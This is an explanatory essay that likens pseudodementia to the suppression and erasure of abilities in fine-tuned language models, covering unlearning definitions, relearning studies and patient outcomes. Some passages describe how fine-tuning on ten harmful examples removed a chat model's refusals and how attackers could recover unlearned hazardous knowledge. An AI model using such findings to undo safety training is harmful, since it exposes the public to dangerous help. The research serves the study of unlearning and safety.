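# Suppressed or erased? Pseudodementia and the loss of capabilities in fine-tuned AI models

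## What does it mean for an ability to be suppressed and not erased?

An artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can lose an ability. This can be a side effect of training the finished model on new material, or developers can do it on purpose to remove private data or dangerous knowledge. The ability is suppressed if the network still holds the knowledge but ordinary questions no longer bring it out, and erased if the network no longer holds the knowledge. Psychiatrists face a similar question with pseudodementia, a condition that resembles dementia but is caused by a psychiatric illness, most often depression, and often goes away with treatment.

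*Pseudodementia in Patients with Unipolar and Bipolar Disorders* (Elefante, Brancati and colleagues, 2024) describes a 69-year-old woman with bipolar disorder who had been depressed for nearly a year. She had episodes of confusion, one of which she could not remember afterwards. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of mental functions such as orientation and memory, she scored 21 out of 30. Her new psychiatrists changed her drugs. Six months after her first visit she scored 25, at one year she scored 30, and over four years she never fell below 29 again. The cause of her recovery is uncertain, because the drugs may have clouded her mind along with the depression. An earlier psychiatrist had raised the doses of several drugs shortly before the confusion began, and the new doctors cut one of them back.

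Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, report a similar course in a language model. They invented people with details such as a birthday, birth city and university, and trained a model until it answered questions about 100,000 of them almost perfectly. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this after all the training on new people, the model answered about 96% of the test questions correctly. The retraining did not include those answers, so the model must have held them all along.

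A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Pretraining runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining text stated facts about the invented people in plain sentences. A first round of fine-tuning then used questions and answers about the same people, which taught the model the question format but no new facts.

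A model's behaviour is what it does when someone asks it in the ordinary way, while a capability is anything someone can get it to do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) divides capabilities into latent ones, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring out, and absent ones, which the model needs training to acquire. The invented biographies don't fit this division, because training brought back old answers that it cannot have taught. Training can add a fact to a model or give access to a fact already there, and the score afterwards may look the same in both cases.

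Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which the model should still perform well. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the field to privacy rules and to requests to remove particular examples from systems already in use. The task is hard because nobody can identify the weights that hold one training example. Training mixes each example's effect with the effects of all the others, so a model, unlike a database, has no entry to delete (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

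### Stored and accessible memories

Psychologists made a similar distinction about human memory in the 1960s. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966), 929 high-school students in the Toronto area each heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The name of a category came before each word or small group of words, such as "four-footed animals" before "cow" and "rat". Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered while looking at the category names, and the other half did so without them. On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students who saw the category names recalled 126% more words than those who didn't, a difference of almost 20 words.

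Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so on average they had stored the same amount. The category names could only affect how much they could retrieve. Tulving and Pearlstone called stored memories "available" and retrievable ones "accessible". Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of someone who cannot recall an acquaintance's name but remembers it later, or recognises it at once among other names.

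Guessing likely animals and weapons seems to explain little of the advantage of the students who had category names. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this against norms for the words that people associate with each category. On a 24-word list where the cues helped relatively little, guessing would explain about 0.16 of a correct word, against an actual gain of 1.7. On a second test, they also gave the category names to the students who had first gone without. These students now recalled more words on every list but one, though never as many as the students who had the names from the start. At least some of the words they had missed were therefore still in memory, but they couldn't recall them without the cues. Tulving and Pearlstone acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether other words had faded altogether.

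For models, the closest counterpart to a category name is a better prompt, because a prompt does not change the weights. Fine-tuning does, so the return of an answer after fine-tuning is not enough to show that it was there before. Zheng and colleagues supported that conclusion by also testing on questions they had kept out of the retraining.

### Two definitions of erasure

Researchers have made erasure precise in two ways, which do not always agree.

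The retraining definition compares the unlearned model with a model that never saw the forget set. Let D be all the training data, F the forget set and R the retain set, which is everything in D except F. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. In this notation, the goal that Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, set for unlearning is

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(R).

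Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run. Each side of the formula therefore stands for a spread of possible models. In the strict version, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call exact unlearning, the two spreads must be the same probability distribution. Matching answers on a list of test prompts are not enough. A looser version, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work, adds a tolerance. For every set W of possible weights,

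Pr[A(R) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, and larger values allow them to drift apart. Retraining a large language model for every request costs far too much, so researchers mostly work with substitutes for the reference model.

A model can meet the retraining definition and still give the right answer on the examples it was meant to forget. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, the forget set holds two circles and a star, and many other circles stay in the retain set. A model trained on the retain set alone will still classify the two missing circles correctly, because it has learned about circles from the others. For this reason, they would call removing particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour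 that the examples represent. The reference model for unlearning a concept is one trained without any instance of it, including instances that nobody thought to put in the forget set.

The information definition concerns what the weights reveal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain it with the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), which is 1948. Imagine that it could just as well have been 1949, and let Y stand for the answer. In a world where Y is 1949, books and web pages would give that year, and training on them would produce somewhat different weights, θ. Unlearning turns θ into U(θ). Deeb and Roger count the fact as fully removed if and only if

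I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which a look at the weights reduces the uncertainty about the answer.

With two equally likely years, the initial uncertainty is one bit. Anyone can get that whole bit from an ordinary trained model by asking it for the year. After perfect unlearning, the weights differ between the 1948 world and the 1949 world only by chance, so an examiner can do no better than guess at random, even with the best possible tools. Partial removal lies in between. If some trace in the weights let the examiner name the year with a justified 90% confidence, the weights would still carry about 0.53 bits.

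This definition distinguishes the information in the weights from the model's answers. A model that has learned to refuse the question names no year, but its weights may still differ between the two worlds as much as before, in which case the ability is suppressed. A model that always names the wrong year scores zero on a test but still carries the full bit, because the examiner can recover the right year by reversing the answer.

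The two definitions give different results when a model can infer the answer from other facts. Suppose the forget set contains every sentence that states the founding year, while the retain set mentions that the WHO marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model trained only on the retain set could work out 1948, so it would satisfy the retraining definition but fail the information definition. Deeb and Roger avoid such cases by limiting their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. The information definition also doesn't measure collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that developers meant to keep. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers would still satisfy the information definition, even though it would remove everything else the model knew along with the founding year. Deeb and Roger check for collateral damage separately by measuring accuracy on retained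 material.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, since that would require many training runs on data from worlds where the WHO was founded in a different year. Researchers instead estimate it by trying to recover the answers from the model.

### What can happen after a loss

After losing an ability, a patient or a model may recover fully, recover partly, fail to recover, or recover and later decline. The 69-year-old woman recovered fully, as far as her test scores show.

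A residual deficit is the part of a loss that treatment or relearning does not restore. Relearning here means fine-tuning a model after a loss to see whether the ability returns. In one set of experiments by Xu and colleagues, an unlearning method lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and relearning raised it to about 77%. Xu and colleagues class this loss as reversible because the remaining gap is close to zero, but their definition sets no threshold for how large a gap must be to count. A good score can also hide a deficit. Another patient of Elefante and colleagues, a 60-year-old woman, improved from 21 points to the full 30, but two years after leaving hospital she still had not returned to her earlier level of functioning. Subtle cognitive problems or her remaining depressive and obsessive symptoms may have been the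 reason.

An ability that has not come back may still be recoverable by a method no one has tried. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, OLMo 2 1B, on facts about real products. Its recall of older facts fell and kept falling even after it had learned every new fact, which on its own would suggest a permanent loss. But most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix.

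Recovery followed by decline is the course easiest to miss with a single follow-up visit. Elefante and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman who became depressed, developed memory problems and scored 25 out of 30. After about five months of treatment, her tests were normal except for divided attention, and she was doing all her own housework again. Her depression did not return, but her short-term memory slowly worsened. Three years after the episode, she scored 20, and a brain scan showed shrinkage in regions including the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

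Palit and colleagues produced a similar curve in a model trained on two sets of invented biographies. They fine-tuned it on new people whose details, such as home towns and employers, came from the same pool of answers as the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though no fact from the first set reappeared in training. It then declined slowly and permanently. This later decline comes from small changes specific to each fact, which build up in the model as fine-tuning continues. The 76-year-old woman's scan suggests a brain disease but does not show when it began.

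One test score cannot tell these courses apart. The 69-year-old scored 25 while recovering to 30, and the 76-year-old scored 25 at the start of an episode, apparently recovered, and then fell to 20. In the model of Palit and colleagues, recall of the first set can pass through the same value three times as it falls, recovers and falls again. On the invented biographies of Zheng and colleagues, a model that still held nearly all the answers scored 10%, and a model that had never seen those people might also score very low.

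### Why the answer matters

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues point out that this reading is still disputed. If that reading is right, the retraining definition suits the purpose well, because the person's records should have no effect on the weights, whatever the model can infer from other sources. Training the model not to mention the person would leave that effect in place. Bogen and colleagues add that a deletion request may have nothing to do with the model's outputs.

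When the goal is to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, removing the influence of a few documents achieves little if the model can get the same information from others. An attacker may also be able to recover suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning the model. Deeb and Roger applied several unlearning methods to facts that models had learned in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require erasure if the knowledge is hard enough to recover, but they worry that developers have no good way to measure that difficulty and have overestimated it before.

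If an ability is suppressed and not erased, a developer may be able to restore it with little training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that refused harmful requests, on ten examples that undermined its safety training. Its score on a test of these refusals fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%, whereas safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples. Recovery from so few examples suggests that the effects of the original safety training had survived. But ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal to a model that never had safety training, and only testing such a model could rule that out.

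## What is pseudodementia, and how do doctors recognise it?

Doctors knew by the 1880s that severe depression could impair thinking and memory. *Dementia Syndrome of Depression* (Nagar, Boazak and Hermida, 2021) traces the idea to Mairet, who described "melancholic dementia" in that decade (melancholia was the older word for severe depression). At the time, doctors most often diagnosed depressed patients who developed dementia with general paralysis, a brain disease later traced to syphilis. Yet many patients with that diagnosis recovered, and some of Mairet's patients probably had only depression.

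Ban (1991), in *Dementia*, attributes the word "pseudodementia" to the German neurologist Carl Wernicke, as a name for "chronic hysterical states mimicking mental weakness". But Wernicke never used the word in his published work, and his student Georg Stertz seems to have been the first to print it. In 1952, Madden and colleagues applied it to reversible cognitive problems in older patients with psychoses, most of them melancholic. Brodaty, in *Depression, Dementia, Pseudodementia, Pseudodepression*, reports that they found such problems in 10% of 300 cases.

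The British psychiatrist Leslie Kiloh made the term widely known in 1961 with a paper on ten patients who seemed to have dementia but had a psychiatric illness. At the time, doctors defined dementia as irreversible, so a patient with that label had little prospect of treatment. According to Brodaty, Kiloh worried that many such patients had untreated depression that antidepressants or electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which induces brief seizures under anaesthesia, could cure. He meant the term as a description of how a patient appears to the doctor, not as a diagnosis.

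Besides depression, the causes Kiloh described were mania, psychosis, catatonia (a state of abnormal movement or immobility), malingering and conversion disorder, in which psychological distress produces what look like neurological symptoms. Elefante and colleagues later found 30 published patients with pseudodementia and bipolar disorder. In 19, the cognitive problems came during a depressive episode, and in seven during a manic or mixed one. Praško (2021), in *Tváře pseudodemence*, adds dissociative amnesia, in which a person suddenly cannot recall particular events, usually recent and critical ones, but keeps skills and general knowledge. Most patients recover fully, though some still cannot remember the events years later.

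The term pseudodementia does not cover some treatable brain conditions. A chronic subdural haematoma, a slow bleed under the skull, can impair memory until a surgeon drains it. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, classifies this as reversible dementia rather than pseudodementia because the cause is not psychiatric.

### Wells's signs

In *Pseudodementia* (1979), the psychiatrist Charles Wells compared ten patients with pseudodementia to people who had true dementia. The ten were aged 33 to 69, six were depressed, and most were strikingly dependent on other people. Wells hoped that doctors who could recognise the condition at the bedside would order fewer neurological tests and start psychiatric treatment sooner.

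One sign is an abrupt onset. The family can often date the start of a depressive episode, and the memory trouble begins around the same time. Alzheimer's disease damages the brain over many years, so relatives tend to notice it late and can say only vaguely when it began.

Pseudodementia patients are also distressed about their memory, because depression makes people dwell on their failings. They describe their memory failures in detail and ask for help. According to the table of signs that Ban reproduces, people with dementia complain less, conceal their mistakes and rely on notes and calendars. The disease can impair their awareness of what they have lost.

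The kind of wrong answer a patient gives shows how hard they tried. A depressed patient may say "I don't know" without trying, and so miss a question they could have answered with a little more effort. A patient with dementia tries and often comes close, which suggests that they searched their memory and the right answer was not there.

Wells also looked for uneven performance, reasoning that a person who has lost an ability should lack it everywhere. Someone who fails a memory test but keeps track of events on the ward must still have some of the memory that seemed to be missing. McEvoy and Wells (1979), in *Case studies in neuropsychiatry II*, describe a woman whose formal examination showed such profound impairment that her doctors first thought she had dementia. They changed the diagnosis to pseudodementia, caused by conversion disorder, after studying how she talked in unstructured situations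 and behaved in hospital. Her response to treatment and a long follow-up supported the new diagnosis.

The pattern of memory loss can differ too. Depressed patients often do equally badly on questions about recent and distant events, while Alzheimer's disease first affects memory of recent ones. Alzheimer's interferes with forming new memories, so it spares old ones for a time. In depression, low effort and poor concentration can make it hard to answer questions about any period of life.

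The last sign is that symptoms do not get worse at night. Many people with dementia become more confused towards evening, which doctors call sundowning, while depression is often worst in the morning. Reynolds and colleagues, in *Bedside differentiation of depressive pseudodementia from dementia* (1988), compared 14 patients with depressive pseudodementia and 28 with dementia before treatment. The depressed patients woke earlier, were more anxious and had lost more interest in sex. The patients with dementia were more confused about time, got lost more in familiar places and had more trouble dressing. The researchers called these findings preliminary.

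Later research casts doubt on several of the classic signs. *The complex relationship between depression and dementia* reports that people with dementia are just as likely to answer "I don't know". It also cites a study at 23 centres in low- and middle-income countries, in which 26.2% of healthy older people, 50.0% of those with depression and 66.7% of those with dementia complained of poor memory. If anything, then, such a complaint points slightly towards dementia. The evidence on uneven performance also conflicts. StatPearls (2025), an online medical reference, describes the answers of depressed patients with memory problems as less randomly variable.

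Even recognising the depression can be hard, because dementia also disturbs sleep, appetite, energy and interest in life. On one version of the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, a score of 25 out of 64 counts as severe. Brodaty calculates that symptoms shared with dementia can account for up to 34 points.

Pseudodementia is also hard to recognise because it is rare. The psychiatrist Walter Brown estimates in *Pseudodementia* (Psychiatric Times) that 0.5% to 1% of patients diagnosed with dementia have a fully reversible pseudodementia, compared with perhaps 10% of people who come for an assessment of cognitive symptoms. A hypothetical sign might appear in 80% of patients with pseudodementia and 20% of those with dementia. Among 1,000 people diagnosed with dementia, ten of whom actually have pseudodementia, the sign would appear in eight of those ten and in 198 people who have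 dementia.

### How depression lowers a test score

To pass a memory test, a patient has to pay attention to the material, store it, recall it and make the effort to answer. Depression can interfere with most of these steps without destroying existing memories. Brown reports that about half of older people with depression do significantly worse on formal tests, mainly in attention, speed and executive functions such as planning and switching between tasks. On a timed test, slowness lowers the score even if the patient makes no mistakes.

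Nagar and colleagues describe a 60-year-old executive who had become confused, withdrawn and unable to look after himself. His doctors suspected frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often begins with changes in personality, and his family considered a nursing home. He scored 26 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short general test. More detailed tests showed problems with attention, memory and executive function, and he was particularly slow at joining numbered and lettered circles in order. After seven sessions of ECT, his mood and thinking improved greatly, and he later scored 30 on the MoCA. His case also shows the limits of Wells's signs, because he had declined gradually over about three years.

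On tasks that demand a lot of effort, depressed patients have even done worse than patients with dementia, according to Nagar and colleagues. Depressed patients do better on tests of implicit memory, which measure the effect of past experience without asking the person to remember anything. For example, someone who has recently read a word may complete a fragment of it more easily, which shows that reading the word left a trace even if the person can't recall it.

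Cued recall, the method that Tulving and Pearlstone used with their students, tests for stored memories more directly. If a hint brings back a word that the patient could not recall unaided, only retrieval had failed. If hints barely help, the patient probably never stored the word or has since lost it. Brown writes that older people with depression usually have no trouble with cued recall, whereas people with Alzheimer's disease do.

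Retrieval is only part of the explanation. StatPearls also points to a problem with encoding, the step at which an experience becomes a memory. Negative thoughts compete for the patient's attention, and low motivation reduces the effort that goes into learning. A depressed woman who cannot remember yesterday's conversation may have barely taken it in. If so, she hardly formed a memory that could be suppressed or erased, and treating her depression will not bring the conversation back, though it should help her remember later ones.

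Doctors can tell poor learning from rapid forgetting by testing a patient's memory right after learning and again after a delay. Depressed people forget at about the same rate as healthy people, while people with neurodegenerative dementia forget much faster. A depressed patient may therefore learn fewer words from a list but retain about the same share of them as a healthy person.

In *Depression and Pseudodementia*, Buccianelli, Marazziti and colleagues (2023) tested 57 depressed outpatients over 65, whose average MoCA score was 21.3, and found that cognitive impairment was only partly related to the severity of the depression. This is weak evidence against depression directly lowering scores, in which case one might expect the most depressed patients to do worst. It is weak because most of the patients were already taking antidepressants and their depression was mild on average. Still,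 the finding leaves room for other causes, including early brain disease.

### What scans and spinal fluid add

A brain scan can reveal a tumour, a bleed or a stroke, but shrinkage is harder to interpret. Elefante and colleagues reviewed published cases of bipolar patients, and seven of the 16 with scan results had a shrunken cortex or enlarged fluid spaces. A doctor who took those changes as proof of dementia would have misdiagnosed those seven (44%). Recordings of electrical brain activity were abnormal in eight of 22 patients. These figures come from case reports, which over-represent unusual patients, so the true error rates could be quite different.

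Other scans measure how the brain works. Buccianelli and colleagues report that reduced blood flow tends to be widespread in dementia, but they don't say how often this pattern would classify a patient correctly. FDG-PET measures how much sugar each part of the brain uses. European specialists in nuclear medicine recommend it for suspected pseudodementia because a normal result makes a neurodegenerative disease very unlikely. An abnormal result is less decisive because two of the bipolar patients had low sugar use in the parietal and temporal regions, which Alzheimer's disease also affects.

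Doctors can test spinal fluid for chemical evidence of Alzheimer's disease, chiefly the proteins amyloid and tau. The executive's spinal fluid and scans were normal, which fitted his later recovery. But Elefante and colleagues note that late-life depression may produce spinal-fluid results similar to those of Alzheimer's, perhaps because the two conditions share some biology. Alzheimer's can also build up for about 30 years, according to Brodaty, so a depressed patient may have it before it causes noticeable symptoms. In that case, a positive result could correctly indicate the disease without explaining the patient's current memory problems.

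Nagar and colleagues describe the available chemical and imaging markers as limited for telling pseudodementia from dementia. There is no established figure for their accuracy at this. Figures from studies of Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers would probably be too favourable, because a depressed older patient with poor memory is much harder to diagnose than either.

### The dispute over the term

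Psychiatrists once divided mental illnesses into organic ones, with visible damage to the brain, and functional ones, without it, and they classed pseudodementia as functional. The American diagnostic manual dropped this division in 1994, and Brown points out that depression involves changes in hormones, the size of the hippocampus and the activity of the prefrontal cortex. The prefix "pseudo" also suggests that patients are pretending, which they usually aren't.

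A more practical objection is that many patients have both dementia and depression. Brown estimates that between 20% and 40% of people with dementia also have major depression. An older StatPearls article criticises the term for implying that a patient has either an organic or a functional disorder, when most have elements of both. *Dementia and depression* (Wormstall, Stevens and Morawetz, 1998) proposed three groups instead: people with dementia who become depressed, people who happen to have both illnesses, and people whose depression causes temporary cognitive symptoms.

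Other psychiatrists have tried to replace the name. McHugh and Folstein suggested "dementia syndrome of depression" in 1978, and StatPearls now uses "depressive cognitive disorders". No edition of the American diagnostic manual has listed the condition under any of these names. *Depression in Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) surveyed experts in repeated rounds, but they reached no consensus on whether depressive pseudodementia is a useful concept.

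Brodaty and Connors (2020), in *Pseudodementia, pseudopseudodementia and pseudodepression*, defend the term as a name for patients with a treatable psychiatric disorder "masquerading as dementia". Identifying these patients matters because the right treatment may reverse their symptoms. Brown accepts most of the criticisms but would also keep the concept, since it reminds doctors to look for depression in anyone who complains of memory loss. If depression is a plausible cause and a quick examination suggests no other treatable disease, he would treat the depression before ordering extensive tests for dementia. This defence applies even to patients who have both depression and dementia, because their depression still needs treatment. But it doesn't show that doctors can tell in advance whose memory will recover.

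### A diagnosis that depends on recovery

In 1981 Caine proposed four criteria for pseudodementia. The patient has a primary psychiatric disorder with intellectual impairment, the impairment resembles that of a brain disease, no known neurological condition explains it, and it is reversible. A doctor can assess the first three when the patient arrives, but has to wait to see whether the impairment reverses. Brodaty likewise treats the diagnosis as confirmed only if cognition recovers when the psychiatric illness resolves.

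This makes some of the evidence circular. Elefante and colleagues chose seven patients who met the criteria for dementia on arrival and no longer did once their mood had recovered. All seven improved because patients had to improve to be included. The series can show what recovery looks like, but not how likely it is for other depressed patients with poor memory.

Doctors often use treatment as a test, and Praško considers a good response to antidepressants a significant help in telling pseudodementia from dementia. A poor response is harder to interpret, because the treatment may have been inadequate. The 60-year-old executive grew worse for months while taking an antidepressant, and if his doctors had stopped there, his decline would have looked like dementia. Recovery is not conclusive either. CHeBA, an Australian centre for research on brain ageing, reviewed studies in which about a third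 of pseudodementia patients later developed irreversible dementia. To learn how often patients recover, researchers have to select them by signs visible before treatment and then follow all of them, including those who do not improve.

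## What happens to patients after treatment?

Connors, Quinto and Brodaty (2018), in *Longitudinal outcomes of patients with pseudodementia*, gathered the studies that had followed such patients over time. They found 18, with 284 patients in all, of whom 238 had depression, 18 conversion disorder, 14 psychosis and 11 bipolar disorder. Follow-up lasted from several weeks to 18 years. By the end, 33% of the patients had developed irreversible dementia, 53% no longer met the criteria for dementia, and the researchers had lost track of 15%. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

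The 33% figure in effect treats every patient lost to follow-up as free of dementia. Among the patients whose outcome is known, the share is 33 out of 86, or about 38%. Applying that share to all patients assumes that the lost patients fared like the rest. If all the lost patients had developed dementia, the share would be 48%.

Many of the lost patients had probably died. In an earlier version of the data, which Brodaty presented for 237 patients, 12% had died and 3% were lost to follow-up, which adds up to the same 15%. Another 26% had improved and 27% were "stable", a total of 53%. Stable patients were not always healthy. Brodaty lists 15 of 16 patients with conversion disorder as stable and none as improved, and Connors and colleagues note that many patients without dementia still had their psychiatric illness.

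Deaths during follow-up can substantially change the apparent risk of dementia. *Pseudodementia: facts and figures* (Bulbena and Berrios, 1986) followed 22 patients for one to four years after they left hospital. Fourteen were still alive, and eight of those showed no signs of dementia. The other six were 27% of the original group but 43% of the survivors, and nobody knows how many of the patients who died would have shown signs of dementia.

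Some older people develop dementia whether or not they have had pseudodementia. To learn how much risk pseudodementia adds, researchers therefore need a comparison group of depressed patients whose thinking was normal.

### Why the results differ so much

In *The course of geriatric depression with "reversible dementia"*, Alexopoulos, Meyers and colleagues (1993) studied 57 older patients admitted consecutively to a hospital for major depression. On admission, 23 met the criteria for dementia, but this impairment subsided as their depression improved. The other 34 had depression without dementia. Over an average of 33.8 months, with check-ups about once a year, 43% of the first group and 12% of the second developed irreversible dementia. After adjusting for differences in follow-up time, the researchers estimated that the chance was 4.69 times as high in the first group.

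These patients had recovered well by the usual measure, the Mini-Mental State Examination. According to Brodaty, their average score rose from 18.6 on admission to 26.4 at discharge, against 27.6 for the comparison group. The discharge scores were therefore similar, even though the two groups' later outcomes were very different. However, the patients with reversible dementia had also been more severely depressed on admission, so their cognitive impairment may not account for all of the extra risk.

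The risk was higher still in a British study. Sáez-Fonseca, Lee and Walker (2007), in *Long-term outcome of depressive pseudodementia in the elderly*, screened all 182 patients admitted to one hospital over three years with moderate or severe depression, and followed the eligible ones for five to seven years. Dementia developed in 71.4% of those with pseudodementia and 18.2% of those whose thinking had been normal, a ratio of 3.9. Only 21 patients had pseudodementia, so the ratio is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.8).

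Sachdev and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Pseudodementia twelve years on* (1990). By Brodaty's account, they traced 19 of Kiloh's patients and followed all the survivors for more than 12 years. One patient's diagnosis had changed to dementia, and another possibly had it. They concluded that pseudodementia was a useful clinical concept. But the patients were only 26 to 63 years old at the start, so many of the survivors were still too young for dementia to be common. Six of the patients had schizophrenia, and six of the eight with depression had died.

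Age explains much of the disagreement. Connors and colleagues found that patients who were younger at the start did better. In Brodaty's earlier version of the data, one of 55 depressed patients developed dementia in studies where the average age was below 73, compared with 67 of 111 (60%) in studies where it was higher.

This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of age. Of the 55 younger patients, 28 came from two studies that followed them for only about ten weeks, which is too short for much dementia to appear. Among the older patients, 39 of the 67 cases came from a single study by Kral and Emery, and without it the share would be 42%. The comparison also uses the average age in each study, so it cannot show how much an individual patient's risk rises with age.

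Kral and Emery found dementia in 39 of 44 patients (89%), while McNeil, in a 1999 study, found none among 13. Age can't explain the difference, because the average was about 76 in both studies. Kral and Emery followed their patients for four to 18 years and McNeil for three, during which five of McNeil's patients died. A longer follow-up should reveal more dementia, but across all 18 studies Connors and colleagues found no link between length of follow-up and outcome. With so few studies and so many differences between them, they could easily have missed a real effect.

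Brodaty lists several other weaknesses. Most samples were small, and the people who assessed patients at follow-up often knew their history, which could have influenced a borderline diagnosis. Researchers seldom used brain scans or detailed cognitive tests to rule out dementia at the start, and some did not define pseudodementia. The pooled figure of 33% therefore combines patients who may have had quite different conditions, so it is a poor guide to any one patient's risk. The risk is probably far lower for a depressed 45-year-old and may well be higher for a 78-year-old.

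### Electroconvulsive therapy and antidepressants

Connors and colleagues report that both ECT and drugs seemed to help, but warn that the studies were poor. Rapinesi and colleagues studied ECT in 20 patients with an average age of 73, and Brodaty reports that all 20 had improved about ten weeks later. He also reports that all eight patients whom Reynolds and colleagues treated with an antidepressant improved. Reynolds's trial was open, meaning that patients and doctors knew what the treatment was, so their expectations could have affected the results. Both follow-ups were too short to show whether the improvement lasted.

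One patient described by Brodaty would have counted as a complete recovery if his doctors had stopped following him after his first episode of depression. He was 78, had never been depressed before, and scored 19 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination. A tricyclic antidepressant did not help. Doctors then admitted him to hospital and gave him another type of antidepressant, a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. His depression lifted and he scored 30. A year later he became depressed again, took longer to recover, even with ECT, and did not fully regain his mental abilities. A third episode responded only partly to ECT and left him with more pronounced problems. A scan showed many small areas of damage in the brain's white matter. He eventually had dementia and needed help with everyday tasks.

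ECT can disturb memory for a while, so a test soon after the last session could miss some of the benefit, because the patient's depression may have lifted while the treatment is still affecting memory. Dybedal, Tanum and colleagues (2013), in *Neuropsychological functioning in late-life depression*, planned for this by testing patients before ECT, soon after it and again three months later. Before treatment, nearly half of their 39 older inpatients had a clear impairment in at least one area of thinking, although none had dementia.

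It is unclear whether antidepressants change the long-term risk of dementia. *Exploring the Complex Relationship Between Antidepressants, Depression and Neurocognitive Disorders* (Neațu, Ioniță and colleagues, 2024) describes some research in which the drugs seem to protect the brain, for example by reducing the build-up of amyloid. In other studies, people who took antidepressants had a higher risk of dementia. But if early dementia can cause depression, doctors will prescribe antidepressants to many people who are already developing dementia, and the drugs will appear harmful even if they have no effect on the disease. Brodaty thinks that treating depression is unlikely to cause dementia.

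### What remains after the depression lifts

Patients who do not develop dementia do not always regain all of their former abilities. *Changes in Cognitive Functioning Following Treatment of Late-Life Depression* followed 45 older patients without dementia whose depression had gone into remission after 12 weeks of antidepressants. The patients and a comparison group of 20 people took the same tests before and after the treatment period. As a group, the patients showed only a small improvement in overall cognitive functioning. Untreated depression cannot explain the small gain, because all 45 had responded to treatment. But some patients had not been impaired at the start, so they had little to regain.

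Younger adults show a similar pattern. *Neurocognitive deficits in depression* (Kriesche, Woll and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 42 studies of adults with major depression. Cognitive problems were milder in remission than during an episode, but patients in remission still had difficulty with attention, learning and memory, and working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use. The researchers urge caution because ten of the studies had a high risk of bias and the rest left important details unclear.

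In *The myth of pseudodementia* (1978), the psychiatrist Shraberg described an 85-year-old man with a lifelong history of depression who recovered only in part. Brodaty recounts that with treatment the man's verbal IQ rose from 86 to 99, or from about the 18th percentile to the 47th, but other deficits remained.

Shraberg called the case "pseudo-pseudodementia", a term for patients who seem to have pseudodementia but turn out to have true dementia. The man's 13-point gain shows that some of his impairment was reversible, but not that all of it was or that his brain was healthy. Shraberg concluded that doctors should treat depression even in patients with lasting cognitive impairment.

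According to Brodaty, patients with pseudo-pseudodementia tend to have persistent problems with memory, planning and spatial tasks. Older age, poor recall of a word list after a delay, and signs of brain disease make this outcome more likely. Yet Alexopoulos and colleagues found no clinical features on admission that distinguished the patients who later developed dementia. They had only 23 patients with reversible dementia, so they could have missed a modest difference.

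### State, scar and trait

A deficit that remains after depression may have begun before it, during it or because of it. In *No Cognitive Scarring Over 20 Years in Recurrent Depression*, Gülpen, Legemaat and colleagues (2026) distinguish three possibilities. A state effect comes and goes with the depression. A scar is lasting harm from depressive episodes, and it builds up as they recur. A trait is a weakness the person had before ever becoming depressed, and it may make depression more likely. All three can occur in the same person.

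If the problem is a state effect, scores should return to normal when the patient's mood does. If it is a scar, scores should worsen with more episodes. If it is a trait, scores should stay low whatever happens to the depression.

Ronold, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *A Longitudinal 5-Year Follow-Up Study of Cognitive Function*, tested these predictions in Norway. They examined 23 young adults during a first episode of depression and again five years later, and 22 of them also after one year. For comparison, they tested 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The patients' average depression score fell from 24 to 9, on a scale where a score below 12 counts as not depressed. Both groups improved by similar amounts between the first and second rounds of tests and then levelled off, so the patients never caught up. After five years, the former patients took an average of 48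 seconds to name the ink colours of words that spelled other colours, compared with 41 seconds for the healthy group.

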